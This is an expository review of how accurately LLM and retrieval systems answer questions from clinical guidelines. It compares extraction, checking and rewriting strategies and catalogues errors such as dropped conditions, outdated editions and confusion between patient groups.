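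They suggest that GPT-4.1 did better because models that do not reason before answering keep more closely to the supplied text. Their figures do not support this, since o4-mini was at least as faithful. The comparison also involves only two models and a difference of two unsafe answers in 70, so it supports few conclusions about reasoning models in general. It does provide good evidence that a model can score almost perfectly on faithfulness and still give answers that clinicians consider unsafe. At an average of one unsafe answer in 70, even the better model could give several a week in a busy department.

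The conditions were also favourable, since every question had its answer in one guideline. Lewis and colleagues advise clinicians to open the source passages every time, but an ambulance crew may not have time to do so.

### The same model with and without the guideline

Researchers can test what the passages add by asking the same model the same questions with and without the guideline text. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues did this in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2026), using five models and a 156-page German guideline on mouth cancer. Jaw surgeons and other specialists wrote 50 questions. For the runs with guideline text, the system added the five best passages to the prompt. Claude Sonnet 5, which was not among the models tested, compared each answer with a reference answer. It scored accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged any answer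 that contradicted the reference or established knowledge, or that made up specifics.

| Model | Answers with a hallucination, without → with passages | Accuracy, without → with passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% → 4% | 3.52 → 4.38 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% → 6% | 3.62 → 4.34 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% → 4% | 3.40 → 4.34 |
| GPT-5-chat | 28% → 4% | 4.18 → 4.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% → 2% | 4.08 → 4.44 |

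Across the five models, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 42% to 4%. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale, with most of the gain in the three weaker models. The gains for GPT-5-chat and DeepSeek were small enough to be due to chance, partly because these models had little room to improve.

The system prompt was the same in both conditions and did not restrict the model to the passages. The improvement therefore came from having the text in the prompt, without the strict rules of the NICE system. The average answer length also fell from 484 words to 264, which would help a reader in a hurry.

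The 42% is less certain than the direction of the change. In an earlier round, three surgeons flagged hallucinations in only 1.3% to 10% of answers from the four open-weight models without the guideline, and in 7.3% of answers from a version of GPT-5 that had it. When the surgeons rated answers again for the paired experiment, they flagged 16.5% of answers overall, close to the grading model's 18.2%. But 98.5% of the time they could also tell which answers had used the guideline, even after the researchers had removed the citations, so expectations may have affected their ratings. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with these surgeons does not prove the grading model unbiased. They found similar drops on 25 further questions, from 32% to 1%, and on 20 questions about a second guideline, from 40% to 4%.

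Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, tested a subject closer to emergency care, using two German guidelines, one on the immediate treatment of stroke and one on narrowed neck arteries. Two specialists rated answers to 85 questions without knowing which model had written them. GPT-4o-mini, the only model tested both with and without the guidelines, got 20.0% correct without them and 57.6% with them, and its wrong answers fell from 32.9% to 15.3%. The rest were inaccurate, but the specialists thought they would not lead to harmful decisions. Among the models tested only with the guidelines, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 70.6% correct and 10.6% wrong.

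These results are much worse than those of the NICE system, and the passages explain a lot of the gap. Vach and colleagues supplied five passages of at most 1,024 characters each, a fraction of the text in the NICE prompt. One of the researchers traced the cause of all 50 wrong answers from the four models with guideline access. In 40 cases, the search had not supplied the right information, for example because it confused surgery on a neck artery with placing a stent, or because a table had become unreadable. In eight, the model had adequate passages but still answered wrongly, for example by misreading the age limits for an operation that removes part of the skull to relieve brain swelling. The other two came from badly phrased questions. The models in this study are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones would probably make fewer reading errors. But newer models could not do much about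 the search failures, except answer from memory or report that the passages were inadequate.

More recent models gain less from the guideline when they already know the subject. In *Guideline‐augmented prompting improves comparative preference and response consistency*, Széll, Yu and colleagues (2026) put 34 questions about anaesthesia for bone and joint surgery to several models and three experienced anaesthetists. A grading model with the guidelines in its prompt chose between each model's answer and each anaesthetist's. It preferred GPT-4o's answer 79.4% of the time when GPT-4o had no guideline excerpts and 91.2% when it had them. For GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, the figures were 95.1% and 97.1%.

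The 97.1% figure does not measure how often GPT-5.2 was right. The anaesthetists had no access to the guidelines, and the grader was GPT-5.2 itself. The grader also favoured whichever answer came second. When it compared two answers from the same model under the same conditions and picked a winner, it picked the second 58% to 76% of the time. Széll and colleagues also asked each model every question three times. Even with the excerpts, GPT-5.2's repeated answers were fully consistent in only 80.4% of comparisons, so two doctors could ask the same question and get somewhat different advice.

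None of these comparisons used an answering model released in the second half of 2026. Newer models will probably be more accurate on published guidelines without retrieval, so Vollmer and colleagues expect retrieval to improve accuracy less. They argue that its lasting benefit is letting readers trace each recommendation to a dated document. Retrieval should also keep improving accuracy on a hospital's own protocols, which are seldom in training data.

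### Checking the answer after it is written

A system can also let the model answer from memory and then check the answer against the guideline. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, built such a system for four European heart guidelines. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions. GPT-4.1-mini then split each answer into claims and compared each claim about the guidelines with five retrieved passages. If it found a contradiction, GPT-5.4 rewrote the claim, up to three times. The researchers ran every question three times under each of four search set-ups, for a total of 1,920 runs.

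They then manually reviewed all 606 of the checker's initial objections, and a physician confirmed the hallucinations. Only 284 of the objections (47%) concerned real hallucinations. In 235 cases, the claim agreed with the guideline and the checker was wrong. The remaining claims were correct according to another source or followed a different version of the guideline.

This matters for the NICE results because GPT-4.1-Mini also graded faithfulness there. The task was easier because the answers came from the passages, but the gap of 0.2 percentage points between o4-mini and GPT-4.1 is still far too small to be meaningful with such a grader. One of the three deductions from o4-mini's score was due to the grader misreading the thyroid recommendation.

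After rewriting, 1.7% of final answers still contained a genuine error that the checker had flagged. The true error rate is higher, because the checker also missed errors. The physician reviewed 100 claims the checker had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found five wrong. From this, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims, or about 452, were wrong. Over 1,920 runs, that is roughly one undetected error for every four answers. The sample is small, however, and the true number could be less than a quarter of this estimate or more than twice as high. The errors were small departures from the guideline, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

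Rewriting also introduced 17 of the 49 flagged errors left in the final answers, sometimes because the checker rejected a correct claim and GPT-5.4 changed it to a wrong one. A second checker could help clinicians decide which claims to look at more closely. When GPT-5.4 reviewed a sample of the accepted claims, it rejected 11, and the physician found 3 of those wrong, compared with 2 of the 89 it had not rejected. However, each extra check delays the answer, and a team treating a patient in shock may not have time for many.

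## Showing the guideline's own words

Checking a rewritten answer takes time and can introduce new errors. Extraction avoids rewriting because the model only selects the parts of the guideline that answer the question, and the clinician reads them in their original wording. The model can still select the wrong parts.

In *SafeLLM*, Ive and colleagues compared four ways of selecting text, using 96 questions about acute care at University College London Hospitals. Two of the researchers wrote the questions to reflect what doctors need to know on a ward, such as which drugs to stop immediately in sudden kidney failure or when to activate the major haemorrhage protocol.

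### Four ways to select text

All four strategies start with the model choosing one guideline, which in the acute-care set averaged about 750 words.

For copying, the prompt contains the guideline, the question and an instruction to return the relevant sentences word for word, preferably the fewest that fully answer the question.

In line selection, software numbers the lines of the guideline before the model receives it. The model replies with line numbers, for example 4 and 12–18, and the software fetches and displays those lines. The model is prompted to select as many relevant lines as possible and to include a line when in doubt.

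The draft-first method has two steps. The model first writes an answer from memory in the role of a junior doctor, including any thresholds and doses it can recall. It then receives a second prompt containing the guideline and the draft, with an instruction to extract every guideline sentence that supports, corrects or adds to the draft. These sentences form the final answer.

Under the minimal safety strategy, the model must select the smallest set of sentences that answers the question, including anything critical to safety. It labels each sentence as answering the question, adding a necessary detail or being critical to safety.

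Only line selection guarantees verbatim text. With the other three strategies, the model generates the displayed text, so it could change a word despite the instruction to copy exactly. In line selection, the software takes only line numbers from the model and retrieves those lines from the guideline. A wrong number brings up the wrong line, but the wording is still the guideline's. Yeung proposed the same principle for healthcare in *Deterministic Quoting*. Commenting on the idea, the programmer Willison (2024) argued that the only way to be certain a model has not altered a text is to fetch it without the model.

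Some models quote guidelines much more accurately than others. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told 14 models to support their answers with word-for-word quotations from four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Software compared each quotation with its source, allowing small differences in formatting. Every quotation from Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed, but two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini, had pass rates of only 69.0% and 66.2%. A hospital using a large recent model could therefore rely on copying, with a similar check to catch the rare error. Line selection is the better choice for a hospital that runs a small model on its own computers, because it keeps the wording exact however weak the model is.

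### Precision and recall

Ive and colleagues compared each of the system's answers with a reference answer, measuring word precision and word recall. Precision is the share of words in the system's answer that also appear in the reference, so unnecessary text lowers it. Recall is the share of words in the reference that also appear in the system's answer, so omissions lower it.

Suppose the reference answer is "Repeat the blood test after three hours", which has seven words. The answer "Repeat the blood test" has a precision of 4/4, or 100%, even though it leaves out when to do the test. Its recall is 4/7, or 57%. The answer "Repeat the blood test after three hours and attach a heart monitor" has a precision of 7/12, or 58%, and a recall of 7/7, or 100%.

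The table shows the average acute-care results for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that hospitals can run themselves.

| Strategy | Answer length | Word precision | Word recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | 45 words | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Line selection | 109 words | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Drafting first | 118 words | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| Minimal safety | 45 words | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Line selection recovered 94% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 83% for copying, but its answers were more than twice as long. At 250 words a minute, they take 26 seconds to read instead of 11. A smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern, recovering 90% of the words with line selection and 81% with copying. Displaying whole sections found by an embedding search gave longer answers than line selection, at least 174 words, and recovered fewer of the reference words, at most 86%.

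Much of the gap between line selection and copying may come from the instructions rather than the line numbers. Ive and colleagues used an instruction to give as many lines as possible for line selection, but as few as possible for copying. Drafting first also used the instruction to give as many as possible and reached only 0.87, so that instruction may not be enough on its own. However, they did not test copying with it.

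The acute-care scores also overstate the performance of extraction in general, because the researchers built the reference answers from lines of the guidelines. Line selection had a recall of only 0.57 on cancer guidelines from Somerset. Those guidelines were longer, and clinicians had written the reference answers in their own words.

### How clinicians rated the selected text

A word score gives a missing drug name the same weight as a missing "and", so three clinicians on the research team rated the answers from line selection and the minimal safety strategy against the original guidelines. They did not rate the other two strategies.

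| Completeness of the 96 answers | Line selection | Minimal safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

The minimal safety strategy left out something important in 16 of the 96 answers, even though its prompt asked for everything critical to safety. Line selection had no major omissions, but 96 answers are too few to show that it never makes them. The four answers that the clinicians rated irrelevant presumably lacked what the doctor needed, but each answer received only one completeness rating, so the clinicians may have recorded these as additions rather than omissions. The ratings were also partly a matter of judgement. All three clinicians rated 12 of the questions, and they fully agreed about completeness on only six.

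One question was how to treat pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. The reference answer included colchicine for three months, lansoprazole to protect the stomach, advice on gut side effects and cardiology follow-up. Line selection included all of these, while copying left out the cardiology follow-up. The minimal safety strategy kept colchicine and the advice to avoid routine steroids, but omitted the stomach protection, the advice on side effects and the cardiology follow-up.

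The missing lansoprazole could matter a great deal, because the anti-inflammatory drugs that doctors usually give for pericarditis can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. A doctor would have had trouble noticing the gap, because each sentence in the answer was correct. The instruction to select the smallest possible set probably caused the omission, since a model can easily class stomach protection as separate from the treatment for pericarditis.

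Extra text can also cause problems in an emergency. *Clean & Clear* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's earlier chatbot, which used a small Llama model to select line numbers. When asked for the intravenous dose of glyceryl trinitrate, a drug that lowers dangerously high blood pressure, the chatbot first displayed blood pressure targets for the next two days and gave the starting rate near the end. Across the six guidelines tested, it found every line in the reference answers, but on average more than half of the lines it displayed were not in those answers.

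Seven doctors tried this chatbot. They took 90 seconds on average to find the answers to three set questions by hand, including locating the guideline on the hospital's intranet, and 34 seconds with the chatbot. The chatbot's time includes typing the questions and waiting for the answers but apparently not reading them, so the comparison favours the chatbot. The doctors rated 82% of the answers to set questions satisfactory for completeness. This fell to 69% when they asked their own questions about a patient scenario, though they rated only 16 of those answers.

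### Why long guidelines changed the ranking

Drafting first did better than line selection on the much longer NICE guidelines. Across the three models tested, it recovered 95% to 97% of the medical terms in the reference answers, compared with 85% to 94% for line selection, and its answers were shorter. With GPT-5 Mini, line selection still had the highest recall for words in general, but its answers averaged 441 words, almost two minutes of reading.

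The NICE guidelines averaged 881 lines, compared with 73 for the acute-care ones. A model that includes every doubtful line will include many more of them from a longer document. Ive and colleagues suggest that a draft helps by giving the model something specific to look for. In an acute-care example about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, the model wrote from memory in its draft that doctors could safely restore a normal rhythm within 48 hours of onset. The second step found the guideline's 48-hour rule, which also required that the attack had no obvious trigger.

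A further test supports this explanation. When an embedding search narrowed the NICE guidelines beforehand, line selection again included more of the medical terms (72% to 73%) than drafting first did (67% to 70%).

The advantage of drafting first may not carry over to a hospital's own protocols. NICE guidelines are public, so the models had probably seen them in training and could write good drafts. If a local protocol gives a different dose, a draft based on the national one could lead the model to the wrong sentence. Drafting first also had the highest recall on the Somerset guidelines, but its answers averaged 223 words, only 12% of which matched the reference answers. A developer could have the second step return line numbers, which would at least ensure that the guideline is quoted exactly, but Ive and colleagues did not test this combination.

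### Exact words that mislead

A system can quote a guideline exactly but choose a sentence that answers a different question. *Clean & Clear* includes a sample prompt asking for the definition of a hypertensive emergency, which is very high blood pressure that is damaging the organs. The definition is in line 0, but the sample answer is line 1, which defines hypertensive urgency, the same high blood pressure without organ damage. The error may have come from paraphrasing the example for publication, but a model that made the same mistake would show the doctor an accurate quotation about a less dangerous condition.

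The model can also choose the wrong guideline. Under the *SafeLLM* prompt, it must pick the closest one if none fits the question, and it has no way to report that the hospital has no guidance on the subject. The doctor could then receive genuine instructions for another condition.

Even sentences from the right document can mislead without the text around them. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people examine 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had made by selecting text from news articles. They found misleading or unclear passages in 30% of the summaries. In one, a sentence about climbers failing to reach the top of Mount Everest came before a sentence that began "That's why" and introduced a plan to collect rubbish from the mountain. The system had left out the sentences about the rubbish climbers leave behind.

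These were older systems working on news, so the 30% is weak evidence of how often current models mislead when used on guidelines. The same problem could still be serious in a protocol, where "If this fails, give a second dose" is dangerous without the line that names the drug. The chatbot in *Clean & Clear* reduces this risk by adding the section heading to every line.

Finding the right text is also much harder in some documents than in short protocols. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) tested models that answered questions by selecting text from research papers. The best, a small model trained for the task, scored 53.6 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall. The best general-purpose LLM scored 48.7.

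### When the answer has to combine documents

*SafeLLM* draws each answer from one guideline, but many emergency patients have several conditions, and a drug for one can interact with a drug for another. Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues (2015), in *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*, looked for such interactions in 12 NICE guidelines published between 2006 and 2011. They found 133 potentially serious interactions involving drugs recommended for type 2 diabetes, only two of which the diabetes guideline mentioned. They found 111 for heart failure, none of which that guideline discussed. The guidelines may have changed since, but the study left out drugs for acute conditions, such as antibiotics, which emergency doctors often prescribe.

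A system that displayed the right lines from two of these guidelines would often show two correct recommendations without a warning about combining them, because neither guideline contains one. Rewriting has an advantage here because a model that writes its own answer can point out the interaction or merge the steps of two protocols into a single sequence. Ive and colleagues accept that some questions require the system to combine information from several sections or adapt an instruction to the situation.

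But models may miss conflicts between recommendations. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, tested this on 12 Chinese guidelines about SGLT2 inhibitors, a group of diabetes drugs. A conflict arises, for example, when protecting a patient's kidneys is a reason to give the drug but the same patient's low blood pressure is a reason to avoid it. The models tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found only 8% to 18% of the conflicts.

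Xie and Du's own system used a model to translate each recommendation into a logical rule, and conventional software then checked whether one patient could fall under two contradictory rules. Its F1 was 0.86, compared with 0.30 for GPT-5. The comparison favours their system because they built the test from its output, which experts then corrected. Models from late 2026 would probably find more of the conflicts than GPT-5 did, but a well-written combined answer is still no evidence that the model has checked for them.

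Rewriting can also make a single document easier to use. In *User-testing guidelines to improve the safety of intravenous medicines administration*, Jones, McGrogan and colleagues (2020) asked 273 nurses and midwives to prepare an unfamiliar infusion in a simulation on their own wards. Half used the existing NHS instructions. The other half used a version that gave the same information in clearer wording, with tables to help with calculations. The researchers had revised this version over three rounds of testing with nurses.

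With the revised version, 48% of participants made no errors related to the instructions, compared with 20% of those using the original, and the median time was 1.6 minutes shorter. The share who made a moderate or severe error of this kind, the study's main outcome, fell from 59% to 49%, but that difference could be due to chance. So a guideline's own words are not always the best. But the researchers tested their new wording before the trial, whereas an LLM produces untested wording for every question. A hospital could get much of the same benefit by improving the protocol itself and having the tool display it unchanged.

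### Adding quotations to a rewritten answer

Some systems write an answer in the model's words and attach a quotation to each claim, so that a clinician can check the claim without opening the guideline. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this with 222 questions that a model had written from the guidelines. They used another model to check whether each quotation supported its claim. On a sample of 70, the results agreed closely with the judgements of two researchers.

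Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. GPT-5 Mini did best, with 78.3% of its claims fully supported. Most of the quotations that did not fully support a claim supported part of it. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended discussing low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation confirmed the dose and the purpose but not the starting week.

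Most of the missing evidence was elsewhere in the sections the models had received. When the researchers had a model search for it, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that were supported rose to 85.1%. Most of its claims were therefore faithful to the guidelines, but a doctor could not have confirmed this from the quotations on the screen. Telling the models to support every point with a quotation improved most scores but did not close the gap.

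An emergency tool could combine the two approaches by displaying a protocol's own lines when one protocol answers the question, and writing an answer with quotations only when it has to draw on several documents. A clinician with only a minute to read would need to know which part of the screen to trust. Yeung puts text fetched from the source on a blue background so that readers can distinguish it from the model's writing. As Willison points out, the model can still choose a misleading quotation or add invented details around it.

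## How a summarised answer can be wrong

A misleading quotation is only one way a summarised answer can be wrong. Some errors are in the stored documents before anyone asks a question. Others arise when the system searches, when the model writes the answer or attaches citations, or when the guidance the clinician wants does not exist. Knowing which step caused an error helps, because improving the model will not correct an out-of-date document, nor will improving the search stop the model from leaving out half a recommendation.

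| Step | What can go wrong | How a reader could notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | The system holds an old edition | Check the edition's date |
| Documents | National or foreign guidance differs from the local protocol | Know the local protocol |
| Documents | Conversion has scrambled a table or flowchart | Open the original page |
| Search | The passage covers the right drug but another age group, condition or concentration | Read the passage's heading |
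| Writing | The answer drops a condition or merges two pathways | Read the whole recommendation |
| Writing | The answer is broader or firmer than the guideline, or changes a number | Compare the wording line by line |
| Citation | The source is real but does not support the claim | Open the source and look for the claim |
| Missing guidance | The model guesses | Notice that no passage supports the answer |

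### Old, conflicting and damaged documents

A system that holds a superseded guideline can summarise it accurately and still give the wrong advice. In 2025, US heart societies lowered the threshold for treating mildly raised blood pressure with drugs from a 10% estimated ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease to 7.5%. Bergamaschi and colleagues give the example of a 57-year-old man with a risk of 8.4%, for whom the old guideline recommends lifestyle changes alone and the new one recommends a drug as well. A summary of the old guideline would look normal, so a hurried reader would notice the problem only if the screen showed the date or they already knew about the change.

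The researchers generated 630 scenarios from changes like this one and ran them on seven of Google's Gemini models. With no reference text, the models' plans followed the new advice in 70.9% of cases on average. Web search added 4.6 percentage points, and supplying the new edition added 15.0. Every model scored well below its no-reference result when given the old edition, so an outdated document store can be worse than none. Document stores also go out of date quickly. Between December 2025 and September 2026, BMJ Best Practice revised 283 of its US articles, and 140 of those revisions substantively changed the clinical advice.

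Models that answer from memory also give old advice. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed between two editions of a guideline. The options included the current advice, the old advice and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time and the old advice 15.1% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, chose the old advice 27.1% of the time. Accuracy declined gradually from older to newer guidelines, with no sharp drop where the training data ended. A model may therefore give outdated advice even when the new guideline came out before its training data ended, perhaps because fewer documents had cited it by then.

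Search tools did not reliably improve accuracy. In a separate comparison, one research tool raised GPT-5's accuracy from 79.7% to 85.3%, while another lowered it to 76.6%. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the system found the right guideline, but a web search added documents that conflicted with it. Newer models would probably score higher, but they can also receive conflicting documents.

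Guidance also differs between places. Bergamaschi and colleagues describe a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a low ten-year risk of heart disease (4.5%). US guidelines recommend a statin for nearly everyone of her age with diabetes, while NICE would not routinely offer her one. On 731 pairs of scenarios built from such differences, the models scored 11.1 percentage points higher on the US version than on the international one. Giving the models the right region's edition roughly halved the gap, but they still followed the international advice only 77.0% of the time on average. Giving them the wrong region's edition sharply lowered the scores for both versions.

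The researchers found that models could apply US criteria for diagnosis or treatment while using British terms, such as "999" for an ambulance or "Hartmann's solution" for a type of intravenous fluid. A British doctor reading quickly could easily assume from the familiar vocabulary that the advice was local.

Two official documents in the same store can also contradict each other. Xie and Du trace most conflicts between guidelines to the number of separate organisations that write them. An ordinary search ranks passages by relevance but doesn't compare them, so it can return one guideline's advice without any sign that another contradicts it. *ARCagent* (2026) describes a system that checks for such conflicts, built for chronic fatigue syndrome, on which official guidance conflicts. The system scored 95.3% on its benchmark, 6.0 percentage points more than a version that began with retrieval.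 An emergency department could apply the same idea to its own protocols by showing local and national advice side by side whenever they differ.

Restricting the search to trusted documents helps too. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Perplexity, a search engine that writes answers with an LLM, on 130 neurology questions. Limiting the search to the websites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals raised the share of correct answers from 60.4% to 78.1% for the weakest version and from 81.2% to 89.0% for the strongest. The questions came from the academy's own guidelines, so the test favoured the restricted search. The two stronger versions gave almost as many plainly wrong answers with the restriction as without it, and most of their improvement came from giving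 fewer incomplete or slightly inaccurate answers.

Even the right edition of the right guideline can lose its meaning when software converts it to text. In a flowchart, much of the meaning is in the arrows, which are drawn lines and not text. Suppose a question in a protocol is whether the patient's systolic blood pressure is below 90, and one arrow leads to a box about giving fluids and another to a box about observation. A converter may output the question followed by both boxes, without showing which box goes with "yes" and which with "no". The model can still write a fluent instruction from this text. Much smaller losses can also matter. Lewis and colleagues blamed indentation alone for their grading model's misreading of the thyroid recommendation.

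No published figure seems to exist for how often tables and flowcharts damaged in conversion cause wrong answers in guideline tools. A clinician reading only the answer would be unlikely to notice such an error. But conversion happens once per guideline edition, so a hospital could have a pharmacist or doctor compare each converted dosing table with the original before anyone uses it.

### The right drug for the wrong patient

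A search can find a passage that is current, undamaged and about the right drug, but applies to a different patient. The dose, route and concentration of adrenaline, for example, depend on the patient's age and condition. Under UK guidance, adults with a severe allergic reaction get 500 micrograms into the thigh muscle, from a solution of 1 milligram per millilitre. Children aged 6 to 12 get 300 micrograms. In cardiac arrest, an adult gets 1 milligram into a vein, usually from a solution ten times weaker.

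The passages on these uses share a drug name and much of their vocabulary, so both keyword and embedding search may give them similar scores. If the search returns the cardiac arrest passage for a question about an allergic reaction, the model can summarise it faithfully and still state double the correct dose, by a route that is dangerous for someone whose heart is beating. Confusing the two solutions causes a tenfold error, because half a millilitre contains 500 micrograms of adrenaline in one and 50 in the other.

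The NICE retrieval test does not show how often this happens. It measured whether the right passage was among the top ten, which it nearly always was, but not whether the other nine could mislead a model. Lewis and colleagues' grading model gave the passages retrieved for their 70 hand-picked questions a perfect relevance score, but a grader could also rate a passage about a drug in children as relevant to a question about the same drug in an adult.

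Bergamaschi and colleagues measured how many unwanted articles a model selects along with the right one. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could choose only one article for each scenario, it chose the right one 58.3% of the time. When it could choose up to nine, it chose 6.2 on average, and the right article made up only 19.2% of the selection. Raising the limit above three improved the plans little, because the extra articles gave competing advice. A developer who retrieves more passages to avoid missing the right one therefore also gives the model more chances to use a wrong one.

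A reader could quickly spot a wrong age group if the tool showed the passage's heading beside the answer. A wrong concentration is harder to spot on the screen, but if the answer states the concentration, staff could still catch the error by checking the ampoule label.

### A dropped condition: the catheter example

Even when the search finds the right guidance, the model can reverse the advice by leaving out a few words. Lewis and colleagues' example of a good match concerns a deep vein thrombosis in the large veins of the groin and pelvis. Doctors can treat some of these clots by releasing a clot-dissolving drug directly into them through a catheter, a thin tube threaded into the vein. The question is whether to consider this treatment for someone who has had symptoms for the past month.

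The matching NICE recommendation tells doctors to consider the treatment for people with symptoms from this type of clot who meet all four of these conditions:

- their symptoms have lasted less than 14 days
- they have good functional status, meaning that they can manage everyday activities
- their life expectancy is a year or more
- their risk of bleeding is low.

The passage's similarity score of 0.95 does not reflect whether the patient meets these conditions. If "the past month" in the question were changed to "the past week", the patient would meet the first condition, but the score would probably stay about the same because the wording would hardly change.

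Lewis and colleagues published the match without a generated answer, so the two answers here are illustrations. A correct answer would be "No. NICE recommends considering this treatment only if symptoms have lasted less than 14 days." A model that left out the 14-day limit might instead write "Yes. Consider it if the patient has good functional status, a life expectancy of at least a year and a low risk of bleeding." Both answers cite the same section of the guideline, and both links open the correct page.

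The wrong answer looks careful because it gives three real conditions, and a doctor may find that the patient meets all of them. The patient could then be given clot-dissolving drugs, which can cause serious bleeding, at a stage that NICE's recommendation does not cover. It would also be wrong to answer that NICE advises against the treatment after 14 days, because the passage gives no advice about those patients. A doctor would need to discuss the case with a specialist.

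An automatic faithfulness check might not catch the error. Suppose the grading model splits the wrong answer into five claims: the "yes", the statement that NICE says to consider the treatment for this kind of clot, and the three conditions. The passage supports the last four. If the model detects that a month is longer than 14 days, it rejects the "yes" and faithfulness is 80%. If it only matches text and accepts the "yes", faithfulness is 100%.

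The same wrong answer could come from an earlier step. Conversion could lose the first item in the list, or the software could cut the list in two when it divides the guideline into passages. A system that displays exact wording could also select only three of the four lines. The clinician would see much the same thing in each case, so to find the cause, developers need a record of the passages the model received.

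This omission is one of the easier ones to catch because the missing condition comes first in a short list. A doctor comparing the answer with the recommendation could find it in a few seconds.

### Why omissions are hard to see

Readers usually check an answer by looking for each of its statements in the source. For the wrong catheter answer, this would confirm all three stated conditions but not reveal the missing one. To find an omission, the reader has to compare the whole guideline with the answer, and so do the reading that the tool was supposed to save. An experienced nurse may notice that a stated dose looks odd, but nothing in the answer would alert them to a missing warning.

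Omissions are also common. They accounted for most of the unsafe answers in the NICE test, and one answer in six lacked something important under the *SafeLLM* strategy that selected the fewest sentences. Bergamaschi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the correct guidance and had the same model sort the remaining errors. The table shows each kind of error as a share of all plans.

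| Main error in the plan | With the relevant section | With the full article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left out a first-line treatment or main test | 1.01% | 1.49% |
| Left out a secondary check or supportive treatment | 0.96% | 2.55% |
| Delayed an urgent step or made it conditional | 1.04% | 1.58% |
| Applied the wrong threshold or patient group | 0.82% | 1.99% |
| All errors | 3.83% | 7.61% |

Omissions made up just over half of the errors in both columns. No clinician checked the sorting, so the exact shares are uncertain. Few errors fell into the most serious category, which covers unsafe doses, contraindicated treatments and missed signs of a life-threatening condition. These serious errors occurred in 0.18% of plans with the short section and 0.34% of plans with the full article.

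One omission concerned an older hospital patient with a dangerously high sodium level and new neurological symptoms. The guidance calls for an urgent brain scan to look for bleeding or damage. The model ordered the scan when it was given the relevant section. When it was given the full article, which deals mostly with fluid calculations, it corrected the sodium but left out the scan. A doctor busy with those calculations might well not notice the omission either.

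### Merged pathways, firmer advice and changed numbers

Guidelines often give separate pathways for early and late disease, or for mild and severe disease, and a model can combine parts of two pathways. For joint pain from suspected Lyme disease that has lasted more than four weeks, the guidance in Bergamaschi and colleagues' study limits the confirmatory blood test to one type of antibody, IgG. With the full article in its prompt, the model called for tests for both IgG and another type, IgM. An unnecessary blood test does little harm, but merging two drug pathways could lead a team to give a second drug that the patient should not have. Each step of a merged pathway appears somewhere in the guideline, so quickly checking the steps one by one would not reveal the mistake.

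A model can also make a recommendation broader or firmer than it was in the source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original research papers. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it dropped a limit on who the finding applied to, turned a past result into a present-tense fact, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

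In one case, a trial found that either of two once-weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In its summary, Llama 3.3 described the drug as an effective and safe option for this group, leaving out the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with placebo. Such a summary may turn out to be true, but it is broader than the trial's conclusion.

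Models differed widely in how often they overgeneralised. When simply asked to summarise 100 medical abstracts, Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 71% of cases, ChatGPT-4o in 48% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 14%. Telling the model to avoid inaccuracies usually raised the rate, to 61% for ChatGPT-4o and from 29% to 67% for DeepSeek, though it fell to 8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For full articles, summaries by the models tested had almost five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion, compared with summaries that experts had written for doctors.

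These figures do not carry over directly to guidelines. A guideline is already in the present tense and already gives recommendations, so two of the three changes matter much less. The models tested are also old by late 2026 standards. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer overgeneralisations at a temperature of zero, the setting that the NICE system used where it could. For guidelines, the most important change is the loss of a limit such as "adults", "after fluids have failed" or "if a specialist agrees". A related risk is a change from "consider" to "give", which turns a treatment that a doctor may reasonably decide against into an order. It is still unclear how often current models make such changes to guidelines. A hurried reader is unlikely to notice them, because the shorter, firmer sentence is easier to read.

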